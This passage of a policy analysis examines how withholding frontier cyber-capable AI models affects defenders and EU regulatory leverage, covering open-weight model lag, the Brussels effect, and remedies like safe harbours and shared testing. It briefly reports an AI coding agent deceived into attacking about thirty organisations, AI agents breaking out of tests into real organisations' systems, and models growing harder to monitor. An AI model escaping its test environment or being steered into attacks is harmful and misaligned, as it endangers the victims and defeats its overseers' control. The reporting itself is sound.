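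Mosk's data cannot yet show whether the wave of disclosures harmed those who update slowly. In the months after the launch, attackers began exploiting only five of the treated firms' flaws within 90 days of publication, too few to measure a trend.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders without access are in the most danger once attackers have a comparable model. Some attackers may already have one, but the easiest date to establish is when a comparable model is released with open weights, because no developer can withdraw it after that. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on security tasks.

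According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best open-weight models in July 2026 performed on cyber tasks like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on 70 short tasks, but only those of November 2025 on long simulated attacks against a network. The simulated networks had no active defenders. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them for the tests.

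That month the institute also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by eight points but never reached the most serious outcome, which the leading models reached in about half the tasks.

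The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the public versions would have done worse. Kimi K3's overall rating is also based on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged in the institute's April tests. If the conditions were the same, the lag is about five months. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released Kimi K3 for download.

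The next Chinese model narrowed the gap further, though researchers disagree about how much. Zhipu, which makes the GLM series, launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects. Zhipu rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium or high severity. Mosk had asked whether excluded countries would respond by building their own defensive models, and GLM-5.3 suggests that China is doing so.

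At the end of September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". If so, Glasswing's head start over the public lasted a little over four months. In June, Anthropic had expected many competitors to need another 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 would also have been available to any attacker about three weeks before the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

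Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked the same model lower. That lag puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because Barry combined many tests into one index, while Fasano and colleagues examined whether the model could build a complete attack by itself. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu and has reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes Barry's index, puts the lag in general ability at about four months.

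Open models may not lag closed ones on some tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open and 7 closed models on the CTI-REALM security benchmark. Under the benchmark's published rules, a model that runs out of messages scores zero, even for steps it has already completed. Without the message limit, the two best open models scored as well as or better than the two best closed ones, and one of the open models cost less than a tenth as much.

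Closed models have also improved. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An open model that catches up with Mythos Preview is therefore still well behind the best closed models.

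In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, Help Net Security reported. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the rate estimated in February, a defender who waits 156 days for access, as ENISA did, is working with tools that can handle tasks less than half as long as the latest models can.

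### Who can finish repairs in time

An organisation has to get access, find the flaws in its systems and repair them before attackers catch up. Researchers commonly give vendors 90 days to prepare a repair, so the table allows three months for finding and repairing combined. It adds this to the wait for access and compares the total with the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI measured.

| Organisation | Wait for access | Repairs ready after | Time to spare if attackers need 4 months | Time to spare if attackers need 7 months |
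|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partner | None | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Joined in the June extension | 2 months | 5 months | −1 month | 2 months |
| Waited as long as ENISA | 5 months | 8 months | −4 months | −1 month |

A two-month wait matters a great deal if attackers are quick and much less if they are slow. A defender who waits five months is late in both cases. The calculation leaves out the time users take to install the repairs and other tools, such as OpenAI's restricted models, which some European organisations could use from May.

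The lag between release dates is also only a rough guide to what attackers can do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute and from the protection defenders have installed. An attacker with stolen credentials for a closed model may need no substitute. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state deceived the company's coding agent into treating its work as legitimate testing and used it against about thirty organisations. Other attackers may be unable to use a new model for months after its release because they lack the skill or computing power to run it.

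### Basic failings and slow repairs

Many security specialists think that access to the best model is a secondary problem. The NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity agency, has said that most ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, rely on poor basic security rather than sophisticated methods. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that such failings still account for most successful intrusions. Even the AI-run campaign of 2025 succeeded against only a few of its targets. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and unchanged default passwords, which a hospital can correct without a frontier model.

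Finding flaws may not be the bottleneck either. Anthropic said that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing them all would take almost two years. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 include flaws found by other members and because disclosures sped up later, but it suggests that a firm short of engineers would gain little from finding more flaws. In May the European Central Bank told euro-area banks to speed up their repairs because of AI (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). A bank can do this with or without access to Mythos.

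Older or cheaper models can also do much of the defensive work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

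The weakness in the sceptical view is that basic failings, though common for decades, did limited harm partly because skilled attackers were scarce. If AI makes attacks easy, the same failings will do more harm. The NCSC expects a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. It also judges that keeping up with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to resilience over the next decade.

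The sceptics' case is strongest for organisations that mainly run other people's software. A hospital or a town council cannot repair Windows, so it gains more from installing updates promptly than from a model that finds flaws. The case is much weaker for companies and agencies that write their own code, because nobody else will fix it for them. Software makers and the operators of custom-built national systems are therefore better candidates than hospitals when a government decides where to press for access.

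## What withholding does to a regulator's leverage

A regulator's leverage is its power to change a firm's conduct, and it usually comes from the firm's wish to sell in the regulator's market. The EU has used this leverage for decades to shape products sold far beyond Europe. But a developer that withholds a model from a market has already given up those sales, so a government pressing for access has less to threaten it with.

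### The Brussels effect

A foreign company has to follow EU rules for what it sells in the EU. Making one product to the strictest standard often costs less than making several versions, in which case the company sells the same product everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) traces the make-up Americans wear and the privacy settings they choose on Facebook to European rules. Companies that have paid to comply may also lobby their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that local competitors have to pay too.

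Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The market is so large that few firms can afford to lose it.
- The regulator has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Whatever it regulates can't easily move away. Shoppers stay in Europe when a rule raises prices, but investors can move their money.
- Firms find it hard or unprofitable to make a separate version for each market.

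According to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, the theory depends most on how difficult it is to split a product into different versions for different markets. The obstacle may be legal, technical or economic. Some firms could split a product but choose not to, because customers elsewhere might resent getting a lower standard than Europeans.

The effect disappears when a firm sells little in Europe. An EU directive on recyclable car parts changed what Japanese and Korean carmakers did but had almost no influence on American ones, which sold virtually no cars there.

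Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the AI Act, then still a proposal, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more and expected the large international firms that dominate the industry to stay in the EU market. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would influence companies and governments abroad.

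Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast for each rule on how early in development it would force a company to make a separate version. Following a rule about training data only in the EU might require two models, so the company would probably train one that satisfied the EU and sell it everywhere. A rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine requires only a line of text in the European version. Tesla made a similarly late split when it reduced its driver-assistance features in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung also warned that developers, mostly smaller ones, might launch in other markets first or avoid the EU.

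ChatGPT appeared three months after their report, and the EU then added rules for general-purpose models to the Act. In 2024 the Council of the EU announced that the law could set a global standard. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* questions that view, and CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* describes a "Washington Pull" towards looser American rules. Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, think the EU's influence is changing and will depend more on partners such as India, Brazil and Japan.

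### Why a vetted programme escapes the effect

A firm facing a strict European rule can follow it everywhere, follow it only in Europe, or stay out of Europe. Suppose complying costs 10 in Europe and another 15 elsewhere. For a public model, maintaining two versions costs 40, and European sales are worth 200. For a vetted programme, treating European members separately costs 1, and their fees are worth 5.

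| Choice | Cost for a public model | Cost for a vetted programme |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule everywhere | 25 | 25 |
| Follow it only in Europe | 50 | 11 |
| Stay out of Europe | 200 | 5 |

The firm applies the rule to its public model worldwide but keeps the programme out of Europe. If the regulator made compliance more than about 2.7 times as expensive, the firm would follow the rule only in Europe. It would withdraw the public model only if compliance became more than 16 times as expensive. The firm would offer the programme in Europe only if complying there cost less than 4.

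Scarcity reduces the EU's leverage further. Bradford points out that a market has less power over sellers who can easily sell the same goods elsewhere. Places in Project Glasswing were so scarce that organisations lobbied for them, so a developer that turned away a French bank could have given the place to a Japanese one without losing revenue.

A developer can split a vetted programme by country even more easily than Tesla can split a software update, because it can approve no applicants from a given country. It can also open the programme first in places with lighter rules and decide about Europe later, when much of the model's head start may be gone. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose Glasswing's members this way, and the mixed membership of the June extension is evidence against it.

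Bradford assumes that strict rules override lax ones because a firm that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the others. A firm that stays out of Europe has to meet only the strictest standard elsewhere. It has also already given up the market access that a regulator would normally threaten to take away.

Withholding can also reduce the regulator's expertise. In May, when Commission officials could discuss Mythos with Anthropic but had no access to it, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. Officials who have never used such a model will find it harder to write good rules for the next one.

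Some duties are still hard to apply to one version of a model and not the other. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share their weights, so if Anthropic secures one against theft to satisfy the EU, it also secures the other. A single risk assessment may also cover much of what both versions can do. The EU therefore probably has more influence over how a developer builds and guards a withheld model than over who gets to use it.

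### Powers over a model that is not on the market

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. It can evaluate a model before release and fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU.

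Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that once these powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as LaCasse reported. But under the narrow reading of the Act, a model with no European users is not on the EU market. The Commission may therefore have less authority over Mythos, the model it most wants to examine, than over models released in Europe. Its power to evaluate models before release may not help either, because a developer could say that it plans no European release.

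The Commission does have authority over the developer's other products. The developer in the earlier example has a turnover of $50 billion. If it earned 15% of that in the EU, it would have $7.5 billion a year at stake there, compared with $20 million from its defensive programme, which would give it a strong reason to cooperate. However, the Commission would struggle to justify restricting a lawful chatbot just because its developer had withheld another model from the EU.

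A regulator also has weak authority over models that anyone can download. According to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights. The EU's AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative can't recall copies from other people's computers.

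Despite its new powers, the EU still depended on developers volunteering access in September, and ENISA still could not get the newest Mythos. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), drawing on heise's coverage, reports that the Commission declined on 11 September to tell reporters which model versions were available in the EU. This refusal makes it harder for outsiders to see what developers are withholding.

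### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission first used the powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some of the most advanced developers had received questions about security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, how they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release.

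The EU also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with its copyright rules. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. A company that ignores a formal request receives another and can then be fined.

A second set of questions concerned the summer's hacking incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to the Reuters reporter Foo (2026). But the AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. dpa-AFX's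 *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported these requests on 9 October.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

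These cases matter for withheld models because the incidents happened during testing, not in a product that Europeans were using. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commission listing loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers must address. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers contest whether the Act covers the incidents. If the Commission's reading prevails, a developer with products in the EU couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in its laboratory. If a court rejects that reading, developers will know, rather than only suspect, that withholding a model shields it from scrutiny.

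The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. In September Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing a model from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about their own models.

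The threat of a recall would be serious for the developer of a chatbot with millions of European users. Recalling a defensive model, though, would hurt European defenders more than the developer, who would lose little revenue. The Commission would therefore be reluctant to carry out the threat, and the developer would know it.

### Withholding as pressure

Apple's dispute over the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the best-known case in which critics suspected a firm of withholding a product to bargain for softer rules. The DMA, which restricts the largest digital platforms, requires Apple to let rival companies' devices and apps work with the iPhone. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release three features in the EU that year, including its AI tools, Apple Intelligence, because of regulatory uncertainty under the DMA. It argued that opening them to rivals could endanger users' privacy and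 security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this an open admission that the features would disable competition.

The pattern of the delay suggests that the DMA caused it. The Commission had placed the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the law's special duties, but not the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024, but not on an iPhone or iPad until spring 2025. A company worried about the law and a company trying to change it would both have delayed the feature only on the iPhone and iPad, so the pattern doesn't show Apple's motive.

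If Apple wanted concessions from the European Commission, it got none that outsiders could see. In March 2025 the Commission specified in detail how Apple had to open the iPhone to other companies' devices. Apple released its AI tools in the EU soon afterwards, but it had announced that schedule in October 2024, so the Commission's decision can't have set the date. In September 2025, while holding back other features, Apple called for the repeal of the Digital Markets Act.

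Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that much of the DMA would have little effect abroad because of the costs of differentiation, and Apple's separate European feature list fits their prediction.

The US government has pressed harder. Galloway and Echikson report in *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* that administration officials threatened to retaliate against European and Japanese regulators who crack down on American companies. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the DMA for "90 percent of issues" in US–EU cooperation on AI, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*.

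### Did withholding postpone the AI Act?

The EU did retreat in 2026, when it adopted an amendment to the AI Act known as the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

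Sources disagree about the reason for the delay. Kingsley Napley's *The EU AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes it to businesses being unable to comply until the EU had finished the technical standards. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish research institute PISM, asserts that the EU acted under pressure from the United States and its technology companies. World Commerce Review gives more evidence of this pressure, citing a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after Big Tech pushback and noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in digital rules. It adds that some people in the Commission and member states supported the pressure.

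Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) describes the changes as mostly cosmetic and reports that supporters talked about protecting Europe's competitiveness. That concern could have caused the same delay without any American threat.

None of this evidence shows that withholding a model caused the delay. The Commission made its proposal five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the dispute over Mythos can't explain the proposal. The amendment postponed other duties but kept the rules on general-purpose models in force, and those are the rules a developer withholding a frontier model would want relaxed. The Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule. Kingsley Napley notes that the amendment also strengthened the AI Office.

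Earlier cases, such as Apple's delay and Meta's refusal to offer its multimodal models, could have added to the general worry about competitiveness. If so, they more likely influenced data protection law, which researchers blame for most of the late AI releases. CEPA reports that the Commission's Digital Omnibus package also proposed to revise data protection and privacy rules. But the study tracing the delays to the GDPR did not reach the press until Markeviciute reported it in July 2026, so the Commission could not have relied on the published findings. A document in which officials cited a particular withheld product as a reason to change a particular rule would be much better evidence of their influence.

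Withholding Mythos seems to have made European politicians more demanding. Members of Parliament asked for access without asking the Commission to soften the Act in return, and Regnier answered by pointing to the powers due in August.

### Signs that the EU still has leverage

Most leading developers have accepted European rules they could have resisted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that did not sign have to prove their compliance some other way. The largest developers also released their public models in Europe on time in early 2026.

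OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the summer's incidents before it could fine them. Even if they did so to look cooperative, companies indifferent to the European market would have had little reason to brief it. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since argued for industry-led safety standards in the EU. Companies that expected to leave would gain little from shaping those standards. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reported in July that the Act was changing company rules from Washington to Tokyo.

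Most of this evidence concerns firms with large public sales in Europe, so it fits the calculation above. The EU can influence how these firms run their main business, but this influence doesn't guarantee EU defenders a place in a small programme.

Financial supervisors may be another source of leverage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already lets them oversee the major cloud companies that banks depend on. *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies too. Banks are valuable customers, and a developer that wants to keep them would have to answer questions from the banks' supervisors.

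The regulator's leverage would grow as banks came to depend on a model, so it would be weakest over a model that no European bank had yet received. That prospect might even make a cautious developer slower to give a first European bank access. A supervisor could reduce that risk by saying in advance how many banks must rely on a supplier before oversight begins.

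## How countries could close the gap

A government can do little to force a developer to admit the country's defenders to a small programme. It can reduce the developer's risk in admitting them, bargain with the developer's home government, or prepare to manage without the newest models. The right choice depends on the cause of the gap. Clearer European rules would not have ended the US order of June 2026, and a promise from Washington would not have settled Meta's doubts about European privacy law.

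### Reducing the legal risk of a defensive release

Advance guidance that binds the regulator would address compliance uncertainty most directly. A developer would describe a planned release, and the regulator would give a written answer that it could not later reverse. The Commission can't bind the EU's Court of Justice, but only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, so its promise not to fine a developer would remove most of the risk. In April 2026, the Commission could have told Anthropic in a one-page letter whether a free test by ENISA counted as placing Mythos Preview on the market.

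Writing such letters would take up a small office's time, and the office may get some answers wrong. The letters have to come within days, because a firm that expects a ruling soon has a reason to wait for it. Data protection law is harder to clarify this way because national authorities can issue their own urgent orders. A promise from Ireland's regulator would not necessarily stop Italy's from issuing one.

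A safe harbour protects a firm that meets certain conditions from penalties, even if a court later finds that it released a model unlawfully. Article 57 of the AI Act already contains a narrow one. National authorities run "sandboxes" in which firms develop AI systems under supervision, and the authorities may not fine a firm that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. But sandboxes are for products still in development, so they don't suit a finished model that a bank wants to use on its own code.

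A safe harbour for vetted defensive use could cap the fine. In the earlier example, a programme for 20 European defenders would earn $20 million a year, cost $5 million to make compliant and lose half its value if the developer waited for a ruling. With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, a chance of about one in 200 of having to pay it was enough to make the developer wait. With a $20 million cap, releasing would be better than waiting as long as that chance was below 60%. At 50%, releasing would be worth $5 million on average and waiting $3.75 million, because a developer that waits earns nothing if the ruling goes against it.

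In an article for CEPA, Ieva Ilves proposed a third remedy, a classified or restricted testing route within the AI Act. It would let authorities evaluate models with strategic cyber capabilities without triggering broad public disclosure duties. The benefit may be limited, because the Act already requires developers to give most technical documents to the AI Office rather than the public, and requires officials to protect trade secrets. The route would help more if its rules also stated that testing by a public agency does not place a model on the market.

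One objection to all three remedies is that the law would be most lenient towards the models that most need regulating. Uuk reports that the campaign groups that urged EU leaders to use their full powers single out Mythos as the model that led this year's jump in systemic risk. An exemption could also spread to other models, because any developer can call its product defensive and Anthropic's public and restricted models now share the same weights.

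This argument is strong against excusing a developer from assessing its model's risks or securing it against theft, but much weaker against promising not to punish an honest mistake about what the law means. Keeping Mythos out of Europe also doesn't protect Europeans from it, since an attacker who stole the model could use it against them from anywhere. A reasonable compromise would protect the developer only if the developer gave named users access for a limited time, reported incidents and gave the AI Office its full test results.

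The AI Office would then need people who could check those results. CEPS wants the Office to test offensive cyber abilities itself instead of relying on developers' claims.

These remedies would have done little for ENISA, because the AI Act accounts for little of its wait for access. They are more relevant to European companies, which don't have the Commission's support when they ask for access.

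### Sharing reviews, as drug regulators do

A developer that has to satisfy several governments separately may leave the smaller ones until last. Drug companies had the same problem, and regulators have since found ways to share the work. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), written partly by staff of the drug company Eli Lilly, reviews the results of two main schemes.

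In Project Orbis, which began in 2019, the FDA coordinates the review of promising cancer drugs with regulators in seven other countries. They share assessments under confidentiality agreements, but each makes its own decision, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. In the Access Consortium, made up of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, regulators divide up an application, and when one has assessed its part, the others check its report.

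The table compares drugs in each scheme with similar drugs outside it. "Earlier application" is the fall in the median delay from a firm's first application anywhere (usually in the United States) to its application in the country shown.

| Country | Access: earlier application | Access: review time | Orbis: earlier application | Orbis: review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days shorter | 395 days | 23 days longer |
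| Canada | 272 days | 5 days shorter | 165 days | 77 days shorter |
| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days shorter | 39 days | 94 days shorter |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days shorter | 233 days | 120 days shorter |
| Brazil | – | – | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Israel | – | – | 75 days | 2 days longer |

Joint review saved time mostly because firms applied sooner. In Australia, it hardly changed how long the regulator took, but firms applied about a year earlier. They had to prepare only one main set of documents and usually answered one set of questions.

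The schemes probably caused only part of this difference. Orbis accepts only drugs that qualify for the FDA's priority review, and firms choose which products to enter, so these drugs might have arrived early anyway. The best example is Tukysa, a breast cancer drug whose maker applied to five regulators within 30 days. At the meeting reported in *Advancing accelerated regulatory review with Real-Time Oncology Review*, a company representative said that the other four regulators approved it within four months of the United States and took about half the usual time to review it. Canada had reviewed nearly 80 drugs or new uses through Orbis by the end of 2025, and *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* finds that Canada's gap with the United States has narrowed. These figures measure only approval, and the drug-launch studies showed that firms can still hold back an approved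 drug because of its price.

A regulator can also rely on another's finished review. Britain's fastest route for drugs that a trusted regulator has already approved takes 60 days, but it excludes the first drug of a new kind. A frontier model is nearly always the first of its kind, so a cautious government would probably exclude it from a similar route.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Access regulators judged that dividing the work would be too slow, so they exchanged information instead. Many regulators can also approve a drug provisionally based on early trial results, provided the firm completes further trials. A government could similarly let its response team use a defensive model for 90 days while the full assessment continued. Ending the team's access would be easier than recalling a medicine, because the developer could close the account.

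### Could joint AI tests play the same part?

The British and American AI institutes have shown that they can test a model together quickly. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before its weights were due for release. But anyone could try this Chinese model, and the institutes didn't need Moonshot's cooperation or any agreement about who else should have access. Their report also did not clear the model for use anywhere.

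Joint tests would gain little by shortening reviews, because no country requires AI developers to obtain an approval that the tests could speed up. A better parallel is companies applying for approval sooner. In the earlier example, releasing a product worth 30 with compliance costs of 10 had an expected value of −5, because there was a one-in-four chance that other governments would then demand the same test results at a total cost of 100. If those governments accepted a single shared assessment and the extra cost fell to 10, the expected value would rise to 17.5.

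Britain could test models for countries that have laws but few experts. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham offers to open up the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. If the EU accepted British results, it would no longer have to rely on developers' own claims, though it would still depend on a foreign body. The institute can also only test models it has access to. By September it had no access to Mythos 5.1, so a country relying on it would have had to wait too.

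A joint test also can't show whether a particular hospital or agency would keep the model secure. Drug regulators don't have to settle that question, but it seems to have been among the points in dispute between Anthropic and the EU.

### Access guarantees and allied exceptions

Only the United States can lift an American export control, so its allies have to negotiate. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they seek standing assurances like those governments use for energy and weapons supplies. Under these assurances, the US would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before doing so, exempt their defenders from the restrictions, and offer remedies if access ended. It would also encourage developers to set up schemes that let allied cybersecurity agencies and infrastructure operators keep access when everyone else loses it.

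Any such promise would probably have an exception for national security, the reason governments give for restricting access, so advance notice may be the most valuable part. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply in June. With two weeks' notice, allied users could have finished urgent work and switched to another model.

Woodward and Rogoyski's own example suggests that allies wouldn't fully trust a guarantee. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

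The United States has drafted an exception for allies before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, with easier terms for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main requirements took effect. Only ten of the 18 allies were EU members, so the rule would have treated Germany and Poland differently even though they share a market and a cybersecurity agency. An exception for named organisations, such as ENISA and national response teams, would avoid that split. The US government used a list of named organisations on 26 June 2026, but only for American organisations and only after the models had gone offline.

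Allies may have to make concessions to get these terms. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI infrastructure. Some allies have leverage, most clearly the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Developers also earn a growing share of their income abroad, so they have reason to oppose restrictions, though that did not prevent the June order.

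### How much a country can run for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries should not try to train frontier models. The United States and China produce all fifty of the top-ranked models, and no other country is credibly on the way to independence. They recommend several cheaper layers of protection, so that a country would still have some tools, though weaker ones, if access were withdrawn.

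| Layer | What it provides | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic hosting | Computers under national control that run open or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapted models | Open models adjusted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | People who can evaluate, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
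| Training a frontier model | Independence from foreign developers | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, plus data centres and staff |

The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the difference between the last row and the others is large enough to remain even if the estimates are far off. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that paid for one would soon have to pay far more for the next.

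Open-weight models make domestic hosting useful, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already holds. Running that copy still requires suitable computers, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, which implies roughly $2 million to $3 million for one 64-chip installation. A national service would need many installations, along with electricity and staff, but a single response team could afford one.

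This fallback looks better now than when Woodward and Rogoyski wrote, since Anthropic's researchers have judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview. But it may not stay available, because in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China has since proposed its own export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights themselves, keep at least two other suppliers and regularly practise switching between them.

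Small countries can also share the expense. The European Commission (2026) has announced a Grand Challenge to develop AI for cybersecurity, and the EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, though a single American site, Colossus 2, has some 550,000. The chips for the gigafactories would still come from abroad. About 70% of the national AI projects in a 2026 index had a foreign partner, usually an American one, so a new data centre can replace a country's dependence on one American company with dependence on another.

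Spending on AI also competes with spending on basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a poorer country would almost certainly gain more protection from a pound spent on updates, passwords and monitoring than from a pound spent on training a model.

### Help for defenders who will never get an account

Most hospitals, councils and small software firms would not qualify for a vetted programme anywhere, including in the United States. CEPS points out that Glasswing began with companies that were already large enough to be included, and that a head start helps only if others benefit from it too.

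National response teams, which help organisations prevent and recover from attacks, could use the model on those organisations' behalf. If 200 hospitals use the same booking software, one team can check it for all of them. Using the model need not be expensive. A million lines of code is very roughly 10 million tokens, so at Glasswing's prices it would cost about $37,500 for the model to read the code 100 times and write a tenth as much as it read. The team would spend more than that on engineers to confirm the flaws, and it would need the vendor's permission to see the code.

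A response team that collects unrepaired flaws becomes a target. Some teams also work closely with intelligence services, which may prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the team to report every confirmed flaw to the vendor within a fixed time. The developer could also sell a service, such as a simulated attack followed by a list of repairs, so that the customer never uses the model directly.

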